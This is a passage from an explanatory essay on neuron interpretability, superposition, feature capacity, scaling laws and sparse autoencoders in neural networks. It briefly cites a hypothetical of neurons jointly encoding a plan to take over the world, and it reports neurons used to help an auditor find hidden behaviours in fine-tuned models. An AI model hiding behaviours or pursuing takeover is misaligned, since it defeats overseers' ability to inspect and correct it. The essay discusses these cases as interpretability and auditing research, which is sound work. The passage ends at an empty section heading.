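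Cammarata also retrained Inception v1 to see what causes the mixing. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer. He then changed the architecture to help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same, and judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer to be easily interpretable. He next trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller networks, one neuron might cover many kinds of car, while the larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars. If a shortage of neurons caused unrelated things to share a neuron, the smaller networks should have had more arbitrary mixtures, but he did not find them.

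This is the strongest evidence in the essay because it comes from changing the proposed causes and observing the result. Its main weakness is that it depends on Cammarata's own judgement of which neurons are interpretable. It also concerns image models, where a person can often recognise a shape at a glance.

Cammarata withdraws another piece of evidence for superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah, who now leads interpretability research at Anthropic, found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no published circuit in which later neurons recover a feature stored this way.

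*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of Inception v1 and found curve detectors that are not apparent from individual neurons, filling gaps in the set of curves that the known neurons detect. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. This splitting is weak evidence against Cammarata, because a large enough dictionary could also split a neuron that detects only cars into makes of car. The new curve detectors are stronger evidence against him, because they suggest that some features are spread over several neurons.

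Neurons can also be mixed without superposition, as they were in the models Bricken and colleagues trained. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on LessWrong, describes three ways this can happen. In the simplest, a layer has two neurons and two features at right angles to each other, but each feature lies at 45 degrees to both neurons' axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though the layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

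### What changed between 1.7% and 70%

Sampling error cannot explain the gap. For a share of 70% in a random sample of 500, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 74%. If the true share were 1.7%, a sample of 500 would contain eight or nine interpretable neurons, not 350.

The two figures use different standards. In 2023, a neuron counted if GPT-4 could write an explanation that predicted its activations with a correlation above 0.7. In 2026, it counted if Cammarata, working with newer AI tools, judged that it had one main meaning. The chess neuron above would fail the first test and pass the second. Better tools presumably account for part of the increase, but measuring how much would require applying one standard to both sets of explanations. The blogger thezvi makes the same complaint in *I Can See Everything*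 about comparing the 1.7% with Cammarata's later figure of 90% for another model.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. Each meaning of the "diy" neuron grew out of the one before, so they are not an arbitrary mixture. But someone who sees the neuron fire could not tell whether the model is reading about Riyadh, whose name contains "iy", or about putting up shelves. Cammarata has a good case that such neurons make sense once we know how they developed, but that doesn't mean a person can read one as a sign of a single thing.

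Some single meanings are also very elaborate. thezvi quotes the essay's example of a neuron for feeling righteous when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. This might be one meaning or a combination of bargains, comparisons and satisfaction. If we allow descriptions to contain more conditions, more neurons will count as having a single meaning.

The 70% would also be too high if the tools found themes that are not there. Let s be the true share of neurons with one meaning, and let f be the share of mixed neurons to which the method wrongly assigns one meaning. If it never misses a neuron that really has one meaning, the measured share is

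s + (1 − s) × f.

If the measured share is 70%, the true share is 62.5% when f is 0.2 and 40% when f is 0.5. Researchers could estimate f by mixing the strongest examples from two unrelated neurons and checking how often the method finds a single theme.

### Counting poles

Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a larger and more recent language model from Alibaba, about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He describes these as preliminary audits and says he has found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

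A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron. Qwen's MLPs are gated, like Llama's, so a neuron's activation is a product of two numbers and can be negative. If the numbers are 3 and 2, the activation is 6, and the neuron adds 6 times its output vector to the residual stream. If they are 3 and −2, the activation is −6, and the neuron subtracts the same amount. Different inputs can produce positive and negative activations, so each pole can have its own meaning.

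Counting poles separately gives a higher figure than counting neurons. For example, 100 neurons have 200 poles, and if 90% of the poles have one job, 20 do not. Those 20 could belong to 10 to 20 neurons, so 80 to 90 neurons would have one job on each side. Even these would have two jobs each, unless one pole is the opposite of the other or hardly ever active. The 70% for GPT-2 XL is a share of neurons, and the negative side is far less important in that model because its activation function never goes below about −0.17. The increase from 70% to 90% may therefore come partly from counting poles instead of neurons.

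### Strong and weak activations

The number of meanings also depends on which activations researchers look at. Imagine a neuron that is active on 10,000 tokens in a large sample of text:

| Activation | Tokens | About chess | Share about chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | 100 | 97 | 97% |
| 4 to 8 | 900 | 540 | 60% |
| Below 4 | 9,000 | 1,800 | 20% |

Someone who looks only at the strongest 100 activations will conclude that this is a chess neuron. But chess makes up only 64% of the activations above 4, and 24% of all activations. We could also weight activations by their strength. If the averages in the three rows are 9, 6 and 2, chess then accounts for 32% of the neuron's total activation. If having one meaning requires 90% of a neuron's activity to be about one thing, this neuron qualifies only when we look at just its strongest activations.

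The neuron's meaning also depends on the other tokens. It has one broad meaning centred on chess if they are about draughts, tournaments and other board games, but not if they are knitting patterns and Korean postcodes. Cammarata says that a neuron's weak activations are usually for related things. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around him, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. His tool used only the words before the token, so it sometimes labelled a use of the Titanic neuron as unrelated when the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat".

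He acknowledges how much these choices affect the result. Considering only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons in the sets he examined most closely were not arbitrary mixtures, though the samples were small. He treats the overall percentage as a rough guide and would have preferred to leave it out, but early readers wanted a number.

Weak activations matter for explaining behaviour only if they affect the model's predictions. An activation of 2 adds only a fifth as much to the residual stream as an activation of 10, but it can still change a prediction when the top options are close, and thousands of neurons can be weakly active at once. Researchers could test the effect by setting every activation below some cutoff to zero and measuring how much the model's predictions change. If the predictions hardly change, researchers can reasonably ignore weak activations when counting a neuron's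 meanings.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) address this question by removing activations according to their strength to find the range that matters. They conclude that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can predict when they fire. Their paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, is the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, which Goodfire published on 10 November. Cammarata is one of the paper's five authors, all of whom work at Goodfire, so it is not an independent check.

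The paper does address two of the problems above. It includes baselines that use random directions instead of neurons, which help show whether the method would find a clear meaning almost anywhere. It also tests descriptions in several ways, including simulation, as in 2023, and input synthesis, which uses a description to produce new inputs for the neuron. To count a neuron's meanings, Tigges and colleagues identify the small circuits it takes part in and group them into "modes". A neuron can have one mode, mostly one, or several. One example is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. The words "Colorado" and "tornado" end in the same three letters but mean unrelated things, so this neuron would have one meaning under some definitions and two under others.

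### What a neuron adds to the output

Researchers can also define a neuron's meaning by what it contributes to the model's output, instead of by what makes it fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron has only one meaning when judged by its output, instead of the two it has when judged by its inputs. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John.

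Part of this consistency follows from the architecture. A neuron has a single output vector, and its activation only changes the size and sign of what it adds. But one vector can promote unrelated words at once, such as "John" and "purple". Shone and Dunlap found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Because this is a share of cases rather than neurons, it could be low even if many rarely used neurons had mixed outputs. They did the work at Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that people can understand language models.

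The experiments also confirm that facts are spread across neurons, since it usually took changes to many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented related concepts, however. A neuron can therefore have a clear meaning without being necessary for any particular fact.

Weights provide another measure of how focused a neuron's output is, without any text. Multiplying the output vector by the unembedding matrix gives the neuron's direct effect on the logit of every token in the vocabulary. The kurtosis of these effects is

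average of (effect − mean)⁴ / (variance)².

Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and much higher when a few values are far from the rest. If a neuron raises the logits of 10 tokens out of 50,000 by 1 and leaves the others unchanged, its kurtosis is about 5,000.

Kurtosis measures how few tokens a neuron promotes, but not whether those tokens are related. The result would be the same for ten words about chess as for ten words picked at random. It also ignores effects that pass through later layers, so a neuron with low kurtosis may still have a clear role. High kurtosis is useful for finding neurons to investigate, but it can't show how many meanings they have.

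### Tests with people

Most of these results depend on the judgement of a language model or the researchers. *Towards Monosemanticity* used a human evaluator who did not know which units were neurons and which were latents from a sparse autoencoder. On a scale that went up to 14, the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the evaluator could not form any hypothesis about it. The latents scored much higher. But the model being studied had only one layer, and Cammarata's results suggest that neurons in larger models are narrower and easier to recognise.

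In a larger test with images, researchers ran three online experiments with 481 people, using neurons and dictionary latents from two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG16. A neuron or latent counted as interpretable if people could recognise a pattern shared by the images that activated it most and then identify it in new images. Comparing neurons obscured a difference between the networks, but comparing latents showed that ResNet-50 was more interpretable. The researchers attributed this to greater superposition in ResNet-50, based on how closely its representations line up with neurons.

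That result fits poorly with Cammarata's view. ResNet-50 has connections that skip over layers, introduced to help deep networks learn. If this kind of architectural change makes neurons clearer, ResNet-50's neurons should have had an advantage. However, the experiments did not test how well people understand what a neuron does on inputs that activate it weakly, and they do not show whether the same holds for language models.

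### Readable neurons in unreadable combinations

Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had only one meaning. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks form part of a plan to take over the world when they fire together. Knowing what each neuron means would not reveal the plan. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and a behaviour can depend on many more than two neurons.

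thezvi quotes the essay's best answer to this, which is that explanations constrain each other like the words in a crossword. Suppose a third neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1.5), where a and b are the activations of the neurons for pointed objects and socks. If both activations are 1, the third neuron's activation is 0.5, and if either is 0 while the other is 1, it is 0. The third neuron should therefore respond to pointed objects and socks together. If researchers have labelled it "tax law", at least one of the three labels is wrong or incomplete. As they explain more neurons, each new label has to fit with more of the others.

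Consistent labels can still be wrong, since Méloux and colleagues found many valid interpretations of their XOR network. But they found fewer when the network had more logic gates to compute, as Cammarata's argument would predict. Checking labels against each other, as in a crossword, also works best when a combination ends up in a neuron that someone can inspect. It helps less when the combination's effect comes from many small contributions or from attention heads.

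Researchers can therefore read a high share of a network's neurons and still have a very incomplete understanding of the network. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put researchers' understanding of leading models' inner workings at less than 0.01%. Chris Potts of Stanford, co-author with Huang of the 2023 tests, called the essay little more than a hunch. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, since labelling a neuron does not explain how the model combines that neuron with others to produce an answer.

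Readable neurons can be useful without a complete explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the model's activations changed its behaviour about as well as trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training.

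## How many features a network can hold

Superposition would allow a layer to hold more features than it has dimensions, but how many more depends on what "hold" means. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) list seven quantities that researchers discuss as capacity. The phrase "number of features" alone can refer to four things:

| Count | What limits it |
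|---|---|
| Features that a layer represents | Nothing, unless their directions have to stay a minimum angle apart |
| Features that a decoder can read out together | How many are active at once, the type of decoder and the error allowed |
| Features that a layer can compute | The number of weights and their precision |
| Latents in a dictionary fitted to the layer | The researcher's choice of size |

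A layer with two dimensions can give each of 1,000 features its own direction. But neighbouring directions would be only 0.36 degrees apart, so even slight noise could make them impossible to tell apart.

### A toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in a small network that compresses n feature values into d numbers and then tries to rebuild them. Each feature i has a learned vector Wᵢ with d entries. If the feature values are x₁ to xₙ, the network computes

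h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ

and estimates each value as ReLU(Wᵢ · h + bᵢ), where bᵢ is a learned offset. Training minimises the squared error. The researchers generated the data themselves, so they knew every feature and how often it occurred, which nobody knows for a language model.

When features were rarely active, the trained networks represented more than d of them. They gave some features a dimension to themselves, dropped others and made the rest share. To measure this sharing, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of a feature as

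Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The sum includes feature i itself, so a feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. Any overlap with other features makes the denominator larger and the dimensionality smaller.

In the earlier example, five features share a plane, and their vectors have length 1 and point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Each feature has two neighbours 72 degrees away, with an overlap (dot product) of 0.309, and two features 144 degrees away, with an overlap of −0.809. The denominator is 1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809² = 2.5, so each feature has a dimensionality of 1/2.5, or 2/5. The trained networks also arranged features in opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra, where each feature has a dimensionality of 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 respectively.

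The five dimensionalities in the pentagon add up to 2, the number of dimensions, d. The total is also 2 for two features at right angles, or for 1,000 evenly spaced features with a dimensionality of 0.002 each. It can never exceed d. Dimensionality therefore describes how features divide up a space, but the total is not enough to determine how many features are in it or whether anything can read them.

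### Why rare features can share dimensions

Shi and colleagues use two features in one dimension to illustrate the benefit of sharing. One feature points in the positive direction and the other in the negative, so h = x₁ − x₂. The decoder estimates x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h). Each feature is active (1) with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other.

The decoder is wrong only when both features are active, because h is then 0 and the decoder misses both. Its expected squared error is therefore 2p². If the network instead stored only x₁ and always guessed 0 for x₂, the expected error would be p. When each feature is active 1% of the time, sharing gives an error of 0.0002 and dropping x₂ gives 0.01, which is 50 times as large. Sharing gives a smaller error whenever p is below ½.

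This works only because the decoder is nonlinear. The best linear estimate of x₁ from h explains half of its variance, no matter how rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore recover a feature poorly even when the network's next layer could recover it almost perfectly.

The pentagon also produces errors when two features are active at once. When one feature is active, an offset of −0.31 cancels its interference with its neighbours, but also lowers its own reading from 1 to 0.69. If two features 144 degrees apart are both active, each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the offset reduces to zero. The feature between them reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, and still reads 0.31 after the offset. The decoder therefore misses both active features and reports one that is absent. If each of the five features is active 1% of the time, two or more are active on only about one input in a thousand, so training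 can still produce a network that represents all five despite these errors.

How rare features must be for sharing to be the best solution depends on the model. Scherlis and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, found an exact threshold for a toy model with a quadratic loss. In that model, sharing can be best for moderately important features if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. A feature that is active with probability p, is +1 or −1 equally often when active, and is otherwise 0 has a kurtosis of 1/p, so it passes the threshold if it is active less than a third of the time.

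### How much directions must overlap

If n is larger than d, the directions cannot all be at right angles. The Welch bound gives the smallest possible value for the largest overlap between n vectors of length 1:

largest |Wᵢ · Wⱼ| ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))).

The bound follows from the n × n matrix of overlaps between every pair of vectors. Each vector has an overlap of 1 with itself, so the diagonal adds up to n, and so do the matrix's eigenvalues. At most d eigenvalues are non-zero, because the vectors have only d dimensions. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared overlaps, and it is smallest when the d eigenvalues are equal, at d × (n/d)² = n²/d. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves at least n(n − d)/d for the other n(n − 1) entries. The average squared overlap between different vectors is therefore at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)), and the largest cannot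 be smaller than the average.

For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the lower bound on the largest overlap is √(9,000/9,999,000), or about 0.03. For a million features it is about 0.032, and it stays there however many more are added, so the bound does not limit the number of features. The bound cannot always be reached. For five vectors in a plane it is 0.61, but the largest overlap in the pentagon is 0.81. In d dimensions, at most d(d + 1)/2 vectors can meet the bound exactly, which is 500,500 vectors for 1,000 dimensions. With more vectors, the largest overlap must exceed the bound, but if some fixed overlap is allowed, the number of directions that fit still grows exponentially with d.

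Overlap close to the theoretical minimum is what we should expect by default, so it isn't evidence that training packed the features efficiently, though researchers sometimes treat it as such. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, compared directions from trained models with random ones. For each set, they divided the average squared interference under the best linear readout by the theoretical minimum. Random directions scored between 1.0000 and 1.0005. All 40 matrices from trained models (24 sparse autoencoder decoders and 16 MLP down-projections) did worse, scoring from 1.0055 to 1.2018. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of a model scored at most 1.0065, so the extra interference came mainly from what the original model had learned.

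### Reading several features at once

Even small overlaps can cause errors when many features are active, because the interference adds up. Suppose all overlaps are 0.03 in size and the decoder counts a feature as active if its reading is above 0.5. If 17 other features are active and all push the reading up, they produce a false reading of 0.51. If some push it up and others push it down, the interference mostly cancels and is typically about 0.03 × √17, or 0.12.

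Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved results for both situations, using the toy model's ReLU decoder and features that are either on or off. If the directions are well spread out and the active features are chosen at random, the decoder very probably identifies all of them as long as there are at most on the order of d/log n. It is guaranteed to succeed on every possible combination only if there are at most on the order of √d. With n fixed, making a layer four times as wide therefore quadruples the number of active features it can typically handle, but only doubles the number it can always handle.

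The width a network needs also depends on the decoder. According to results that Shi and colleagues review, recovering every combination of k active features with a single linear map requires a width that grows almost as fast as k². A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of each activation vector requires a width of order k log(n/k), where n is the total number of features. If n is one million, going from 10 active features to 100 multiplies the required width by nearly 100 for the linear map, but only by about 8 for the search. A transformer layer does too little computation to run such a search, so a researcher with a powerful decoder may find features that the network cannot use.

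In both cases, the required width grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, so a layer can hold very many readable features if few are active at once.

### Why computing costs more than storing

A network stores the features "plural" and "past tense" if a later layer can read each of them. It computes with them if it produces something new, such as a feature that is active only when both are. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs that could be combined this way.

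Hänni and colleagues (2024) designed a layer that computes all of these pairs with shared neurons. As Shi and colleagues describe it, each ReLU neuron adds up a random selection of the features and subtracts 1. If only one of them is active, the neuron outputs ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, and if two are active, it outputs ReLU(2 − 1) = 1. A linear readout checks whether "plural" and "past tense" are both active by averaging the outputs of all the neurons connected to both. Other active features can turn on some of these neurons, but if few features are active, most of the neurons output the correct value.

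The width required for n features grows as (log n)⁸ if each input feature has its own coordinate, and roughly as √n if the inputs are in superposition. Both results assume on/off features, a fixed limit on how many are active, and weights designed for the purpose. They also describe growth at very large n rather than at realistic sizes. For a million features, (log₂ n)⁸ is about 25 billion.

Adler and Shavit (2024) proved a lower bound on a network's width by counting the information in its weights. Suppose a single architecture must be able to output a million pairwise combinations in any order, depending on its weights. There are about 2 to the power of 18.5 million possible orders, so the weights must hold at least about 18.5 million bits. If each weight holds one bit and the network has a single d × d matrix, the width d must be at least about 4,300. For n′ outputs, the width must grow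 at least as fast as √(n′ log n′).

Representing the outputs without computing them takes a width of order log n′, if the number active at once has a fixed limit. Going from a million outputs to a trillion would double the width needed to represent them, but would raise the minimum width needed to compute them in the example above from 4,300 to about 6 million. Both tasks require directions that a decoder can tell apart, but computing the outputs also requires weights that specify which function to compute.

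The lower bound assumes a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight. It applies to an architecture that must handle every order, so a network built for one function can be smaller. The bound therefore does not contradict Hänni and colleagues, whose layer always computes the same list of pairs. Adler and Shavit also designed networks that come close to their bound, with a width of order √n′ × log n′, when at most two input features are active. Allowing k active features multiplies the required size by a factor of order k × 2ᵏ × log n, and k × 2ᵏ alone is more than 10,000 when k = 10.

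Errors are another problem for a network that computes in superposition. A small error in reading a feature does little harm if nothing else depends on it, but when a network computes in many steps, each layer passes its errors to the next. Hänni and colleagues computed many layers of logic in superposition by alternating them with layers that clean up the errors, which doubles the network's depth.

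### What trained networks compute

Training may not find a solution that can be built by designing the weights. Braun and colleagues (2025) seemed to have found an example where it did, in a network with 50 ReLU neurons that had to output ReLU(x) for each of 100 rarely active features. The network's loss was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, so they concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

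Shi and colleagues report that Bhagat and colleagues (2026) later traced the advantage to an accidental part of the task, in which the correct output for each feature also included small amounts of the others. When they removed this mixing, the advantage disappeared. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) also trained a network on the unmixed task. With squared error, it handled half the features and ignored the rest. When they raised errors to a higher power, it spread its errors across all 100 features. With the fourth power, each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron was shared by 10 to 12 features. Copying one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons switched the largest output to match in every pair they tested, which is good evidence that they had understood how the network encoded features. But the outputs were only about 81% as large as they should have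 been.

The choice of loss can change how many features a network computes, even when its width and task stay the same. As a simplified example, suppose a network can have either no error on 50 features and an error of 1 on the other 50, or an error of 0.8 on all 100. The total squared error is 50 in the first case and 64 in the second, so ignoring half the features is better. If the loss uses the fourth power of the error instead, the totals are 50 and about 41, so computing all 100 imperfectly is better.

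Borobia and colleagues found a similar dependence in 400 small networks. They calculated how many features must be active before no linear rule can be sure of recovering one of them. The number was one in networks trained with squared error. In networks trained with the fourth power of the error, it rose from about 4.5 in the narrowest to 10.5 in the widest. Before training the widest networks, they had recorded a prediction of 10.8, based on the narrower ones. This is a rare example of a feature count predicting a result in advance, though only for the worst case in very small networks.

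Claims that a network computes in superposition also need to be checked against a baseline with random weights. Hänni and colleagues showed that every pairwise combination of features can be read from a suitable random layer, with an error that shrinks as the layer gets wider. A probe that finds "plural and past tense" in a language model therefore does not show that the model learned to compute it.

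### Explaining loss by overlap

The most ambitious attempts to explain behaviour with feature counts concern scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as the model grows. In a typical scaling law, the loss above some minimum is proportional to 1/sizeᵅ. Doubling the size halves this excess loss if α is 1, but reduces it by only 7% if α is 0.1.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) derived an exponent from the toy model. They set the frequency of the i-th most common feature proportional to 1/iᵃ. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing weight decay, a training term that normally shrinks weights. Making it negative pushed every feature's vector towards length 1, so the network represented all the features.

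With weak superposition, the network represents roughly the d most common features and ignores the others. Its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features, which falls as 1/dᵃ⁻¹ if a is above 1 and n is much larger than d. For a = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by 13%.

With strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and its loss comes from interference between them. The average squared overlap between two features is about 1/d, where d is the network's width, so the loss also falls as 1/d, halving when the width doubles. In networks with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, Liu and colleagues measured exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different frequency distributions.

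The exponent rises above 1 if feature frequency drops steeply from common to rare features. About d²/2 features can have small overlaps, and the remaining rare ones overlap more. If these rare features account for most of the loss, the loss falls as 1/d²⁽ᵃ⁻¹⁾. The measured exponents roughly followed the larger of 1 and 2(a − 1), but the researchers did not derive this rule from a full solution of the model.

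They then tested the theory on four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the unembedding matrix as the feature's direction. Every token had a non-zero vector, which indicates strong superposition, and token frequencies had an exponent a close to 1. The theory therefore predicts that loss falls as 1/d, an exponent of 1. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, a series of models from DeepMind, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results.

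These exponents are close to 1, but they are weak evidence for the proposed cause. The fit had 18 parameters, 16 of which were minimum losses, one for each combination of model family and dataset. Including these is reasonable because some text is inherently harder to predict, but only the other two parameters determine the shape of the curve. The average squared overlap between token vectors also fell roughly as 1/d. The same would be true of random vectors, so this result confirms the geometry that the theory assumes but does not show that interference causes the loss.

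Wider language models also tend to be deeper. Liu and colleagues assume that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate, and they expect depth to matter more in models above 70 billion parameters. Training models that differ in width but not depth would test the theory more directly.

Even if the theory is right, the network's width and the presence of strong superposition explain the exponent, not the number of features. When there are far more features than dimensions, the average squared overlap is about 1/d whether there are 50,000 features or 50 million. The predicted exponent is 1 in both cases, as long as the feature frequencies do not fall too steeply.

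### Explaining loss by the number of skills

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model learns indivisible pieces, called quanta, such as a fact or the skill of continuing a numbered list, and that the number of quanta it has learned determines its loss. A model learns the most useful quanta first, and the k-th most useful one matters on a share of tokens proportional to 1/kᵅ⁺¹.

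Once a model has learned n quanta, its excess loss comes from the tokens that need quanta it has not learned. Adding up their frequencies gives an excess loss proportional to 1/nᵅ. This is the same calculation as for weak superposition, with skills in place of features and a = α + 1. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the excess loss also falls as 1/Nᵅ for a model with N parameters. If a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn each quantum, n grows as D^(1/(α + 1)), where D is the number of examples, so the exponent for data is α/(α + 1). For α = 0.4, doubling the parameters would reduce the excess loss by 24%, and doubling the data by 18%.

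Michaud and colleagues first tested this on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks. Each subtask asked whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even, and some subtasks were much more common than others. As networks grew, they went quite suddenly from failing a subtask to solving it, roughly starting with the most common subtasks. The average loss over all 500 still fell smoothly, approximately as predicted. In this dataset, the number of subtasks learned explains the loss, and anyone who knows how common each subtask is can roughly predict which additional ones a larger network will learn.

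The evidence from language models is much weaker. The loss of the first six Pythia models fell with an exponent of 0.083, but a seventh model did not fit the trend. If the theory is correct, the frequencies of the quanta should fall with an exponent of 1.083. To check this, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those with similar loss gradients. Many groups matched a recognisable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24. The researchers consider this compatible with 1.083 because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

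Exponents in that range give very different predictions. An exponent of 1.24 implies that α is 0.24, so a model with ten times as many parameters would have 42% less excess loss, compared with 17% less if α is 0.083. The researchers also had to choose how many groups to divide the tokens into, and their method assumed that each token depends on a single quantum. Yet the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, which in their theory means that those tokens depend on several quanta. They acknowledge that it might be simpler to suppose that learning is gradual and there are no discrete quanta to count.

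### Other explanations of the same curves

Both papers cite Pythia models in support of their theories, but their exponents look incompatible. Liu and colleagues found that the number of parameters grows roughly as width to the power 2.5, so their exponent of 0.91 for width corresponds to about 0.36 for parameters. This is more than four times the 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured.

Part of the difference may come from how the researchers fitted the curves. Liu and colleagues subtracted a minimum loss, while Michaud and colleagues described the mean loss itself as following a power law. Suppose the loss is 2 + 1/N⁰·⁴, where N is the number of parameters in some convenient unit. Increasing N from 1 to 10 lowers the loss from 3 to 2.40. Subtracting the minimum loss of 2 gives an exponent of 0.4, but fitting a power law to the loss itself gives about 0.1. A theory can therefore seem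 to fit or fail depending on how researchers summarise the data.

Different mechanisms can also produce the same exponent. Liu and colleagues discuss an earlier model in which many parts of a network perform the same task with independent noise. Averaging over more parts makes the squared error fall as 1/width, without superposition. They argue that this applies mainly to networks with more capacity than their task requires, which may not describe language models. In other theories, scaling depends on how finely a network can approximate the structure of its data.

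*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) extends the superposition account from width to training time. In its model, the rate of learning depends on the statistics of the data only when features are not mixed together in superposition. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) instead describes training as a series of hops between algorithms. Michaud and colleagues assume a power law for how often skills are used, but the 2023 paper derives one for waiting times from an exponential distribution of the barriers between algorithms.

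In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) present a theory that predicts how loss falls with the amount of training data without counting features or skills. It uses two properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as they get further apart, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the context gets longer. They report a close match with GPT-2- and LLaMA-style models trained on two datasets, without adjusting any parameters to fit the results.

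Cagnetta and colleagues' theory competes with the quantization model, which also predicts an exponent for data, but not directly with the superposition account, which concerns width rather than data. The quantization model requires knowing how often a language model uses each of its skills, and researchers' best estimate of this is very uncertain. Cagnetta and colleagues' theory requires only statistics that researchers can calculate from the text.

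## How many features a learned dictionary finds

Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so researchers often count the latents in a sparse autoencoder instead. They choose that number before training, and it is hard to say whether it measures anything about the network.

### Width, sparsity penalty and L0

The width of a sparse autoencoder is the total number of latents in its dictionary. L0 is the mean number of latents active per token. If three tokens activate 10, 20 and 30 latents, L0 is 20, whether the dictionary has 4,096 latents or a million.

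The sparsity penalty controls L0. Suppose an activation vector is the sum of three directions at right angles, in amounts 3, 1 and 0.4, and the dictionary has one latent for each. Training minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the latents' activations. For a direction present in amount a, the best activation z minimises

(a − z)² + λz,

so z = a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2. With λ = 0.5 the cutoff is 0.25 and all three latents are active. With λ = 1 only two are active, and with λ = 4 only one. L0 has gone from 3 to 1 for the same vector.

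Many newer autoencoders have no sparsity penalty. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so researchers choose L0 directly. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. Raising k from 32 to 80 increased the share of variance explained from 86% to 90%. This improvement is modest for two and a half times as many active latents, and it gives no reason to regard either value of k as the true number of active features.

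### From thousands to millions

The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely in 2023 had 4,096 latents, eight times the number of neurons in the layer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues report in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) that in 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of latents from Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI did something similar with GPT-4.

Claude 3 Sonnet is far larger than a one-layer transformer and probably represents more features. But the two counts can't show this, because the researchers also made the dictionaries much larger. Bricken and colleagues' largest dictionary was 32 times the size of their main one, and both were trained on the same network.

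Wider dictionaries find features that narrower ones miss. For example, one of the 2024 dictionaries had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller dictionary lacked. This shows that the smaller dictionary was incomplete, but not how much the larger one still missed.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, which an unlimited dictionary would return and a smaller one would summarise. Zhang and Wang (2026) explain in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that a dictionary too narrow for the number of concepts has to leave some out or make them share latents. If it is too wide, some latents never fire or several represent the same concept. Nobody knows the right number of concepts for a language model, so researchers cannot simply set the width to match it.

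### Splitting and composition

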